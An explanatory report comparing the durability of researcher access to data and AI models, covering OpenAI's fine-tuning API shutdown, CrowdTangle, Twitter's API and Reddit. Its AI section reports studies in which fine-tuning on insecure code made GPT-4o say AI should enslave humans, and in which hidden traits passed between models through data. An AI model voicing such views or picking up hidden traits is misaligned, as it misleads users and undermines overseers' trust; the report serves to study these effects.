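# How long research access lasts: voluntary company programs compared with access required by law

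## What does it mean for research access to last?

Research access is the permission and the practical means for outsiders to study data or a system that another body controls. Much of social science and a growing part of AI safety research depend on it. A political scientist tracing a rumor needs posts stored on a platform's servers. An economist studying wages needs records that a statistical agency has promised to keep confidential. A researcher studying how a commercial AI model changes under further training has to ask the developer to run that training, because the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, stay on the developer's machines. Each of these researchers can lose access because of someone else's decision.

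Platform data are the posts, reach figures and other records that a social media service holds. Meta voluntarily shared them through a dashboard called CrowdTangle, and Twitter did so through a free API (application programming interface, a channel through which a program requests data or services from a company's system). Both companies later withdrew this access, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires the largest platforms to give researchers data. Restricted-use microdata are records on individual people or firms that researchers may study only under confidentiality controls. In the United States, census law provides the legal basis for much of that access. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on chosen examples or rewards, which changes how the model behaves. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release, and outsiders have so far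 fine-tuned closed models because developers chose to let them.

That last arrangement is already ending for alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. Two alignment papers that *Nature* published in 2026 used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027.

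### How fine-tuning through an API works

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes how to fine-tune a model. The researcher first writes a training file in which each line pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. The file needs at least ten examples. OpenAI suggests starting with 50, though research projects often use thousands. The researcher uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and creates a job that names the file, the base model (the existing model to train) and the training method. OpenAI's machines then adjust the weights so that the model's answers move towards those in the file, which takes minutes or hours. The researcher then receives an identifier for the new model, sends it prompts, and can compare its answers with the original model's to see what the training changed.

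The researcher receives an identifier for the fine-tuned model, which stays on OpenAI's computers. The identifier works for as long as OpenAI keeps the base model running. A sociologist who downloaded a million posts before a platform closed its API may still have the posts. A researcher whose base model has been shut down still has the training file and the saved answers, but can no longer query the fine-tuned model.

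### Why sampling is no substitute

The easier way to study a closed model is to sample it by sending prompts and collecting the answers. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts what a researcher might do with a model into five categories.

- Sampling runs from basic prompting to seeing the probability of each possible next word fragment and choosing the rule that picks among them.
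- Fine-tuning includes training on examples, training on rewards (reinforcement learning), and training with a loss function of the researcher's own, the loss function being the score that training tries to reduce.
- Inspecting means looking at the internals, such as the weights or the activations they produce for a given input.
- Modifying means changing those internals, for instance by switching off a component to see how behavior changes.
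- "Meta" access covers what surrounds the model: its training data, snapshots from earlier in training, related models of other sizes, and plain facts about how the developer built it.

A gap in the meta category can invalidate a study. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behavior to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on that model.

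They then coded 66 AI safety papers by the access each had used. Of the 19 papers on alignment, almost 75% involved fine-tuning a model. None of the 19 used an API. Eleven used models that the researchers or their own organization had built, and eight used openly released ones. The sample leans towards industry because it began with the publications of five AI companies and research groups, then added papers that cited them. It also stops in April 2023. Still, it gives a fair idea of what alignment researchers do when nobody restricts them. Outsiders had a harder time. In interviews with 12 researchers, seven, all with their main posts in universities, said that access often decided which projects went ahead. One, whose question was entirely about how models respond to fine-tuning, said that without a practical way to fine-tune them, "I basically won't be able to do the project".

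Some of this work has since moved onto the API. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. A version trained in much the same way on secure code showed nothing similar. Sampling the original model on those questions would not have revealed the behavior, because it appeared only after training on the insecure code.

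Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, tested whether pasting training examples into the prompt could replace training on them. They told the small model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that was not in the number format. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining outputs through OpenAI's API. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. When the researchers put the same data in the prompt instead, the preference did not change.

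Researchers can do some of this work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. Betley and colleagues also found their effect in one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models. But the effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, and Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. A result from one model may therefore not hold for another, so anyone who wants to know about a particular closed model has to train that model.

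Much the same holds for tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that fine-tuning helps bring out dormant harmful behavior. They also concede developers' concern that leaked training sets and bypass methods could help people misuse a model.

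### Who can end the access

What it means for research access to last depends on the basis for that access. The weakest basis is being a paying customer, because the seller can change or drop a commercial product. OpenAI's standard agreement allows it to update its services but requires it to notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the services do. Under a version for US government buyers, the customer then has five business days to decide to end the contract, on thirty days' notice, and can claim back unused fees if OpenAI discontinues a service altogether, though the refund does not restore access to the model.

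When a company retires a model, customers can sometimes still get it from another seller. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, set March 31, 2027 as the last day for running fine-tuned GPT-4o, about ten weeks after OpenAI's date. But Microsoft asked new customers to start by March 31, 2026, and a researcher who switched would have to repeat the fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud.

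A voluntary program, such as the former CrowdTangle, gives people access because they are researchers, often free or at a discount. The company that holds the data can change or end the program at will. Participants have paid little or nothing, so they have little money to reclaim, but they can protest publicly and ask funders, journalists or legislators to pressure the company.

A negotiated contract can require a company to provide access for a stated term. The company can end access when the term runs out, or earlier if the contract allows it. The researcher can sue over a breach, though courts more often award money than order a company to keep a service running. Even a promise of advance notice alone is useful. In its cloud terms of August 2020, Google promised to tell customers at least 12 months before it discontinued a service, which is long enough to finish many studies.

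In a public commitment, a company states what access it will give and when it would withdraw it. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) asks AI companies to publish policies with criteria for extending, rolling back and withholding access. A company can rewrite such a policy whenever it likes. Researchers can use the published policy to show that the company broke its own rules, but this harms the company only if people are paying attention. The paper also classes fine-tuning APIs as a reversible form of access, unlike released weights, which cannot be recalled. Reversibility makes APIs appealing to cautious developers, but it also means that researchers can lose their access.

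A statutory permission is a law that allows a body to admit researchers without obliging it to. US census law is an example. The agency can turn down a project or shrink its program, and the legislature can repeal the permission. A rejected researcher can revise the proposal, reapply or lobby, but has no right to the data. The permission does protect officials who want to share data, because it makes sharing lawful.

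A legal mandate requires a company to give access to researchers who meet stated conditions, as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does for platform data. The company cannot lawfully end that access, but a legislature can repeal the mandate, and a court can narrow it or strike it down. A researcher who is refused access can complain to a regulator that can investigate and fine the company, but this takes time, and the company may comply late or badly in the meantime.

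These bases for access range roughly from private convenience to public duty, but each is not necessarily stronger than the one before it. A contract binds a company more tightly than a public commitment does, but only toward the people who signed it. Access that the law only permits may serve researchers better, if a willing agency funds it well, than access under a mandate nobody enforces.

### What has to stay the same

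Durability is how long access continues with its scope, price, eligibility rules and usefulness broadly intact. A closing date captures only part of that.

One part of lasting access is continuity, meaning that the same thing stays available without a break. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication needs sustained access to the same model even after newer ones replace it, and Bucknall and Trager asked developers for this in 2023. The owl experiment shows how briefly a model can remain available after a study is published. The study appeared in *Nature* on April 15, 2026. One week later, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 nano and its fine-tuned versions on October 23. Anyone who wanted to repeat the main experiment on the original model had about six months to do so, and for most of that time had to be an existing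 customer.

Scope is what a researcher may study and do. It can shrink even while some access continues. A developer that ends fine-tuning but still sells sampling has removed one of Bucknall and Trager's five categories of access and kept another. Price can have a similar effect, since a fee that is minor for a company can shut out a university group. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that even plain sampling gets expensive when the results have to be statistically significant.

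Eligibility rules determine who can get access. OpenAI first excluded organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, 2026, it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, so a lab that had stopped using its models for a couple of months to write up results could lose access.

Lasting access also includes notice before changes. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster retirement. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their fine-tuned versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. That was three months' notice, and OpenAI listed no safety or compliance reason beside the dates.

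Working access is access that people can use in practice. Researchers can lack it even when their access looks fine on paper. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide still explains every step of the procedure, below a notice that new users cannot begin. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

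### A four-year example

A legal right to access usually comes with a delay, which must be weighed against the risk of closure. In an example with invented figures, a researcher has four years and two possible sources of access. The voluntary source opens immediately, with a 15% chance at the end of each year that the company closes it permanently. The mandated source opens after 18 months of rule-making and applications, with a 2% chance at the end of each year that a repeal or court ruling ends it.

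Voluntary access has an 85% chance of remaining open at each of three year-ends, so its chance of lasting all four years is about 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Its expected usable time is the sum of each year's chance of being open, 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 + 0.61, or about 3.2 years. Mandated access has a 94% chance (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) of being open in the last year. But researchers get no access in the first year and at most half a year of access in the second, so the expected usable time is 0.49 + 0.96 + 0.94, or about 2.4 years.

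The less secure voluntary program yields more expected research time than the mandate, and would continue to do so as long as its yearly risk of closing stayed below about 34%. The mandate would yield more expected time if the wait for it to open were less than about eight months.

Which source to choose depends on what an interruption would destroy. A team that runs a self-contained experiment every few months loses only its future experiments when access ends, and should take the 3.2 years. A study that is worthless unless finished needs an unbroken run, and its chances look like this:

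| Unbroken access needed | Voluntary | Mandated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 96% |
| 2 years | 85% | 94% |
| 2.5 years | 72% | 94% |
| 4 years | 61% | 0% |

The mandate is more likely than a voluntary program to support a study of two to two and a half years. It cannot support longer studies, because only 30 months remain once access opens. For a measurement that has to happen in year four, the mandate has a 94% chance of providing access, compared with 61% for a voluntary program.

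Advance notice also improves these odds. Suppose the company running the voluntary program had to announce any closure a year ahead, and that the chance of an announcement at the end of each year was still 15%. A two-year study that started immediately would be certain to finish, and the chance of four unbroken years of access would rise from 61% to 72%.

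## What happened to CrowdTangle and the free Twitter API?

Researchers had relied on CrowdTangle and Twitter's free API for years. In February 2023, Twitter gave users of the free API about a week's notice that free access would end, and it replaced that access with paid plans that few universities could afford. Meta let CrowdTangle deteriorate over several years, then closed it in August 2024 after five months' notice. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, now covers more data than CrowdTangle did, but it excludes most journalists and lets researchers export much less of the data.

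### CrowdTangle's slow end

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created CrowdTangle in 2011 and offered it to digital publishers such as BuzzFeed, CNN and Vox, according to *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (Kerr, 2024). Tech Policy Press' *Independent Researchers and Journalists Mourn the Loss of CrowdTangle* dates it to 2012 and says Silverman meant it for organizers and advocates who wanted to see what people in their networks were discussing. Neither account mentions researchers among the first users. Researchers began using CrowdTangle after Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free for them and for media partners.

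CrowdTangle users could search public posts across Facebook and Instagram, track the growth of particular pages and groups, and rank posts by likes and comments. Researchers and journalists used it to trace Russian influence operations, accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory and false claims about COVID-19.

CrowdTangle never covered all of Facebook. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) describes a database of more than 6 million pages and groups, including all those with at least 100,000 followers or members, plus some smaller ones that users had asked CrowdTangle to add. Researchers who study unreliable news sites tend to request those sites' pages, so the smaller pages may have been a skewed sample. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) puts the cutoff lower, at 25,000 followers, but with either cutoff the tool showed little beyond large public accounts.

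Facebook's main complaint was about the rankings. CrowdTangle counted engagement, such as likes and comments, but not reach, the number of people who saw a post. A post that angers a small audience can get more comments than one seen by millions, so ranking posts by engagement does not show which were seen most. Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes* (2024) reports that Facebook repeatedly pushed back on news stories and Twitter accounts that relied on the tool, arguing that its data could be incomplete or misleading. The company had a point about the measure, but it also held the view counts that would have shown which posts were seen most, and CrowdTangle's users could not see them.

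According to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* (2024), CrowdTangle was at the center of many internal debates at Meta, and in 2021 the company abruptly disbanded the team that supported it and stopped taking new users. New users were therefore shut out about three years before CrowdTangle officially closed. Existing users kept their accounts, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* says reduced support had made the tool "regularly unusable".

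Meta reportedly kept CrowdTangle online until it felt it could meet the DSA's data-sharing requirements another way. On March 14, 2024, it told users that the dashboard, API, historical data and browser extension would be unavailable after August 14. Users could download historical data until that day. In its notice to users, CrowdTangle said that Meta's "data-sharing products are evolving alongside technology and regulatory changes" and that closing the old tool would free resources for the Content Library. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that relying on CrowdTangle for misinformation research "may have caused confusion" because it was not designed to measure reach. Ulrike Klinger, a scholar of digital democracy, found the closure emails "surprisingly devoid of any guidance" on how to move to the replacement.

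RIP CrowdTangle, a memorial website that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research put up the day before the shutdown, lists the protests against the closure in order. More than 180 organizations and researchers signed a letter from the Mozilla Foundation, and 56,000 people signed its petition. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta that covered the planned closure among other things. A letter on behalf of 51 organizations followed in May, and later 17 members of the US Congress asked for a delay of at least six months. *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that the Mozilla and May letters asked Meta to keep the tool running until January 2025, past the US presidential election.

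Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading and deficient tool" and asked researchers to give the Library a real chance. Meta adjusted the Library's application process after researchers complained. It also set up live dashboards for the European Parliament elections, which the memorial site attributes to pressure from the Commission. But it shut CrowdTangle down as scheduled on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US election.

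### The Meta Content Library

The Library consists of a website for searching and browsing posts and an API for researchers who write code. Researchers must analyze the data from the API inside a clean room, a remote computing environment from which they cannot copy it.

Meta released a test version of the Library before it announced CrowdTangle's closure, but the early version was limited. According to Meta's changelog, in January 2024 the Library covered only verified personal Instagram accounts and those with at least 50,000 followers. Researchers could not yet fetch comments on posts. *Meta is getting rid of CrowdTangle*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, presents a side-by-side test by three organizations, which judged the Library less transparent and less accessible than the tool it was about to replace.

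Meta has since expanded the Library, which by April 2026 covered posts from Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels, along with Marketplace listings and fundraisers. Researchers can read and search comments and search for text in images. They can also see how many times a post has appeared on screen, which is close to the measure Meta had criticized CrowdTangle for lacking. The count includes any appearance of at least a quarter of a second and repeat appearances to the same person, so it measures views, not the number of people who saw the post. It can also be up to 17 days old. It is still a real improvement, because researchers can now compare the posts people reacted to with the posts that appeared on their screens.

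Meta has also lowered the minimum size for an account to be included in the Library. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) measured how this change affects the Library's coverage. From July 16 to November 6, 2024, they ran a sockpuppet, a researcher-controlled account with no real person behind it, on Instagram. They set it to favor content about the US election and recorded every post that Instagram's Explore feed recommended to it, all of which came from public accounts. Between March and June 2025, they searched for the same posts in the Library, then calculated how many came from accounts below each of Meta's limits.

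| Minimum followers | When Meta adopted it for viewing posts from personal Instagram accounts | Share of the sockpuppet's posts from smaller accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | April 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2% |

Their main result is that researchers could reach about half the posts that Instagram had shown to the account. That share is almost exactly what a 25,000-follower limit would allow, but Meta had lowered the limit for viewing posts to 1,000 before the search began, and the higher limit now applies only to downloading them. The calculation also applies each limit to every account, whereas Meta's viewing limits apply only to unverified personal accounts, not to businesses or creators. And because the Library gives posts new identifiers and cannot look them up by web address, the two researchers had to match posts through searches and manual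 checks, which can miss some. So "half" better describes the posts researchers could download than the posts they could view, and the follower limit now excludes few posts from viewing.

The Library has other gaps. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields that Instagram sent to the user's browser and 100 that the Library's API returned, or 42%. The missing fields include some whose names suggest fact-checking labels, content warnings and reduced distribution. Meta does not document these fields, so some may be useless, but researchers need this kind of information to tell whether Instagram limited the reach of a false post. Posts that users delete or Meta removes also disappear from the Library, including those that moderators remove because they are harmful.

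#### Who may use it, and what they may keep

Meta admits people to the Library if they are affiliated with a university or with a nonprofit that has research as a main purpose. ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, reviewed applications at first, and France's Secure Data Access Center had taken over by April 2026. Meta does not decide on applications itself, so it cannot simply turn down a critic, which is one advantage over a purely internal program.

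Commercial newsrooms do not qualify for the Library. They were CrowdTangle's original customers, and Nieman Lab notes that they could use it without applying. Meta told US senators that people without an academic or nonprofit affiliation could use the statistics in its Business Suite, which is built for advertisers, or go to outside companies. Fact-checking organizations that work with Meta did get access to the Library. Like other users, a nonprofit newsroom that qualified could publish graphs and tables from the Library but no personal data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism pointed out that a reporter who used it to find someone inciting violence could not name that person.

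Some researchers who formally qualified for the Library were still waiting when CrowdTangle closed. In a survey that Mimizuka and colleagues ran while CrowdTangle was still available, 19 respondents had applied to the Library. Six had been admitted, one had been turned down and the other 12 had no outcome to report. The numbers are small and come from the Library's first months, so they are better evidence about the handover, when people needed the Library, than about the Library today.

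Researchers lost the most in their ability to download data. The May 2024 protest letter, which the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) published, objected that the Library had stricter limits on use and retention than CrowdTangle although it held the same type of public data. The limits are still stricter. Meta lets approved users of the website download posts from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes, and from Facebook profiles and Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. Nothing the API returns may leave Meta's clean room. According to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, the system deletes users' output data and local files on the first of every month, and researchers may not upload their own datasets. A political scientist therefore cannot bring in survey answers and match them to posts.

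Meta says the deletions protect privacy, because if someone hides or removes a post, researchers' copies should disappear too. That is reasonable, but it also means that a second team running the same analysis a year later will be working with different data.

Each researcher may retrieve 500,000 records a week. Bekavac and Mayer found that the ten most commented posts in their data had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so collecting the comments on a single post could use up the allowance for weeks. In interviews that Mimizuka and colleagues held between October 2024 and February 2025, one European researcher called the API "barely usable" after describing the repeated logins and virtual machines needed to reach the data. An American said the caps made it "virtually useless" for his kind of work. Meta (2025) has since added near-real-time dashboards and a way to track the weekly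 allowance, and says researchers can request a larger one.

The Library has also changed. In July 2025 Meta cut the number of results that an ordinary API search can return at once from 500 to 100. It retired version 3.0 of the API on July 31, 2025 and version 4.0 on December 10, with about a month's notice each time. The data remain available after a version is retired, but anyone whose code depends on that version has to rewrite the code. Meta's clean room is free, but the University of Michigan's alternative began charging for use in January 2026, according to the *FAQ* published by SOMAR, the archive that runs it.

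For university researchers who want to look up public posts, the Library in 2026 is probably better than CrowdTangle was in 2020, but it is worse for those who need to keep a dataset or combine it with another. Reporters have mostly moved to other tools. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026) describes Arbiter, an AI tool that gathers posts from platforms' APIs, academic data collections and commercial scraping companies, which automatically copy data from web pages. Deutsche Welle in Germany, Chequeado in Argentina and Rappler in the Philippines have started using it.

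### Twitter's free API

Twitter opened its API in 2006, and academics took to it quickly. Tweets were short, public and easy to collect, and politicians and journalists wrote a lot of them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data, Twitter began to vet applicants and limit downloads. But in 2021 it created a free tier for academic research.

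That tier was unusually generous. Approved researchers could search the full archive of public tweets, while ordinary API users got much less. A Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023) puts the allowance at about 10 million tweets a month. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) tested whether the searches missed any tweets and found that the samples were almost complete across a wide variety of search terms. Researchers who needed more data could get the Decahose, a live feed of a random 10% of all tweets, at low cost. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* used 53 million tweets from it.

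Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022. That December, USC Viterbi (2022), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, reported that researchers could still use the academic tier at no cost. In early February 2023, Twitter announced that free access to the API would end on February 9. The Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free* reports that more than 83 organizations and 450 individuals signed an open letter within about a week of the announcement.

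The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reports that Twitter launched its paid tiers only in March, said that it was "looking at new ways to continue serving" academics, and then started cutting them off anyway. No free academic tier followed. A former employee told the Reuters reporter Sheila Dang that Twitter made the decision because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover.

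Mimizuka and colleagues list new prices ranging from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. A researcher on the $5,000 plan would need ten months and $50,000 to collect what the academic tier had allowed in one month. The Enterprise tier, the next one up, cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month. In an open letter that Nieman Lab published, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research compared this tier with the Decahose, which had been supplying about a billion tweets a month. The most expensive Enterprise plan would supply a fifth as many at about 400 times the price.

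Some researchers lost access while they were collecting data. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements using an API field that named the application behind each tweet. The paper reports that the researchers lost both the field and their free access during the project. They could have collected the missing tweets later only by paying.

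*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) says that Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets. The company began to require permission each time researchers shared tweet IDs, the numbers that let another team fetch the same tweets and check a result. Researchers who still have a downloaded dataset after losing access may therefore have trouble using or sharing it.

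The company, now called X, later raised the price of its cheapest tier to $200 a month for 15,000 tweets, a third more per tweet. X also set up a separate application route for research that falls under the DSA. Of 31 applicants in the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, nine were accepted, nine were refused and 13 had no result yet. One doctoral student had used the earlier API to study how politicians discuss climate change. He applied to continue with similar work, and X told him that his application was incomplete or lacked enough detail. X's handling of researchers' requests later contributed to a €120 million EU fine.

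### How much research stopped

Everyone agrees that the closures hurt research, but it is hard to say how much because most of the numbers come from people who were campaigning against them.

In spring 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research asked researchers which projects the end of cheap Twitter access would put at risk, and they named over 250. Later that year it ran a survey on what had happened. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (2023) reports that more than 100 projects had been canceled, halted or moved to other platforms. Conference notes on snurb.info, a media researcher's website, describe what appears to be the same survey, with answers from 168 research groups and about 60% of projects stalled, canceled or moved. Most respondents blamed the API changes.

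The second set is more useful because it covers projects that had already changed course, not ones that might. But it counts abandoned studies together with those that moved to another platform, which lost some time and comparability but still pursued the same question. "More than 100" is therefore an upper bound on the number of abandoned studies. Researchers who had lost a project also had more reason to answer the survey than those who had not, so 60% is probably too high for Twitter research as a whole.

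The coalition surveyed its members and other users in May 2024, three months before CrowdTangle closed. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports 36 responses from 34 organizations. Thirty-two respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied to the Content Library, and four had been admitted. The predictions of harm came from a small group of heavy users, who were likely to expect it.

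Unlike a survey, a publication count doesn't depend on who chooses to answer. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases for studies that mentioned Twitter data in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They read at least 50 results from each database and found that between 80% and 97% used Twitter data or reviewed work that did. After removing duplicates, they had 27,453 studies from 2006 to 2023, which had been cited about 1.3 million times. The number of studies rose every year until 2022, then fell by 13% in 2023.

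That 13% is a weak measure of the damage. It may overstate the drop, because the search ended around December 12, 2023, and databases take time to list new papers. But if most papers published in 2023 used tweets collected before the paywall, as Murtfeldt and colleagues assume, the real drop would come later. A single year of data isn't enough to separate these two effects. The count is much better evidence of how heavily researchers had relied on access that one company chose to provide.

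Jacob Montgomery, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, had used CrowdTangle to gather posts by candidates for national office in democracies around the world. He wrote on the memorial site that the project, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, "has now ended". Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media stopped publishing its monthly list of the Facebook accounts that spread the most low-credibility news, because it had no other way to search by website. Both projects relied on repeating the same measurement, and researchers cannot go back and collect the measurements they missed.

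Some teams found other ways to collect data. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that followed Facebook through CrowdTangle from early 2022 until its Facebook data stopped on August 14, 2024. The team wrote its own scraper for Instagram and saw no systematic discrepancies, but Facebook's pages were harder to scrape, and the Content Library's clean room did not work with the project's software. This left a gap in the Facebook data from August 2024 to January 2025, which the team hoped to fill later. Scraping can allow a study to continue, but it takes programming time and the platform may block it.

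Publication counts also miss studies that researchers could not start while events were unfolding. Researchers told Reuters that without the API they could not work out where false claims came from, or how they spread, during Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 and the Israeli airstrikes on Gaza.

### Reddit and Pushshift

Reddit restricted its API a few months after Twitter did. Many researchers had never used that API directly and had relied on Pushshift, an independent archive that copied Reddit's posts and comments and let people search their full text. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) counts several hundred users in its community and notes that each request could return five times as many items as Reddit's own limit of 100. In April 2023 Reddit announced new rules, which *Reddit Rehab* (2025) traces to its wish to stop other companies from training AI on its data. From July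 1 it allowed registered programs 100 free queries a minute and charged third-party apps $0.24 per 1,000 calls beyond that. Almost 7,000 communities went private on June 12 in protest, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), but Reddit went ahead. The main trouble for researchers was losing Pushshift, which Reddit cut off in spring 2023 and later reopened only to approved moderators. Researchers could no longer use it to search years of old discussions. The price mattered less, because at 100 items per query the free limit still allows a million items in under two hours. Some researchers applied to Reddit for access. One American scholar told Mimizuka and colleagues that she never heard back, and another learned of his rejection from a Reddit employee at a workshop.

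### How the three cases compare

The grades in the table compare what researchers had after each change with what they had before. "Good" means broadly intact, "partial" means noticeably worse or available only to some, and "poor" means mostly gone. The grade for notice reflects how much of a typical study someone could finish in the time given. The CrowdTangle column counts the Content Library as CrowdTangle's continuation, which is generous to Meta, since users had to apply again and rebuild their methods.

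| Part of durability | CrowdTangle and the Content Library | Twitter's free API | Reddit and Pushshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Partial: a replacement existed, but many users were not yet in it | Poor: the academic tier ended after about two years | Partial: Reddit's API continued, Pushshift closed to researchers |
| Scope | Partial: more data to view, much less to download | Poor: far fewer tweets at any price a university could pay | Partial: recent posts remained, searching old ones became hard |
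| Price | Good: free in Meta's own clean room | Poor: from nothing to between $100 and $210,000 a month | Good: free within limits that suit most studies |
| Eligibility | Partial: universities and research nonprofits, few newsrooms | Partial: anyone who can pay, plus some DSA applicants | Partial: research applications often went unanswered |
| Notice | Partial: five months, but newcomers lost access in 2021 | Poor: about a week | Partial: under three months for the API changes |
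| Working access | Partial: clean room, weekly cap and monthly deletion | Poor: most academics could not afford useful amounts | Partial: usable for current posts, weak for history |

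## Why do companies withdraw access they once offered?

Meta, Twitter and Reddit gave different reasons for cutting back research access, but one explanation fits all three. A company keeps a voluntary program as long as it gains more from the program than it loses. The program's value to researchers affects that decision only if some of the value reaches the company, and often little does.

Offering access can bring a company goodwill, findings it can use, revenue, and a smaller threat of regulation. Any of these benefits can shrink even while researchers keep using the data as before. Goodwill matters less to managers who don't care what academics think of them, and outside findings are less useful once a company has its own analysts. A free program's lack of revenue matters much more to a company short of cash, as Twitter was after its takeover, than to a rich one. Lawmakers can also lose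 interest in the subject, which reduces the threat of regulation.

Reasons to withdraw access can also arise without warning. Maintaining access takes engineers, and the company may want them for other work. Researchers' findings can embarrass the company, as CrowdTangle's rankings embarrassed Meta. A scandal such as Cambridge Analytica can make a privacy risk that managers had tolerated look reckless. The data can also become useful to other companies, as Reddit's posts became useful to AI developers.

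The weakness of this account is that someone can nearly always find a cost that rose before a program closed. It also needs to explain why other programs lasted.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A company may also have reason to end a program even if none of this changes. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a promise worth making today is no longer worth keeping when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that doesn't want houses built on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is the best thing to do, and people who foresee this build anyway. Patents have a similar problem. The prospect of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

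In both cases people act early on what they expect the government to do later. The government then takes those actions as given and ignores how its policy influenced them. Kydland and Prescott show in a two-period model that the government's later choice matches the best original plan only if the later policy doesn't affect people's early decisions, or if its effect on those decisions doesn't change the overall result.

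Researchers write software, train students and start long studies because they expect access to continue, and the company benefits from that work. In an invented example, researchers will build tools for a company's data only if they expect five years of access. The tools and the resulting papers are worth $10 million to the company, all of it in the first two years, and the program costs $1.5 million a year. The company ends up $2.5 million ahead if it keeps its promise, and $7 million ahead if it closes the program after two years. But researchers who expect an early closure will build nothing, and the company will gain nothing. It would do better to accept in advance a penalty for closing early that is larger than the $4.5 million it would save by breaking the promise.

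A sensible promise of research access needs exceptions, which a company can later stretch. A company that had promised never to suspend access would have to keep a program open even after a serious data leak. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* illustrates this drawback of strict rules with a flood on a river that seldom floods. Under a firm rule against bailouts, innocent people who lost their homes would get no help.

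The platform closures are fairly weak evidence of time inconsistency in this strict sense, because something else had changed in each case. Twitter had a new owner, Reddit faced demand for AI training data, and Meta was preparing for the DSA. But Kydland and Prescott also point out that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people decide today, which describes Twitter well. The managers who opened the free academic tier in 2021 wanted researchers to rely on it, but the owner who ended it in 2023 had not promised to keep it and was looking for savings.

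### Researchers who cannot easily leave

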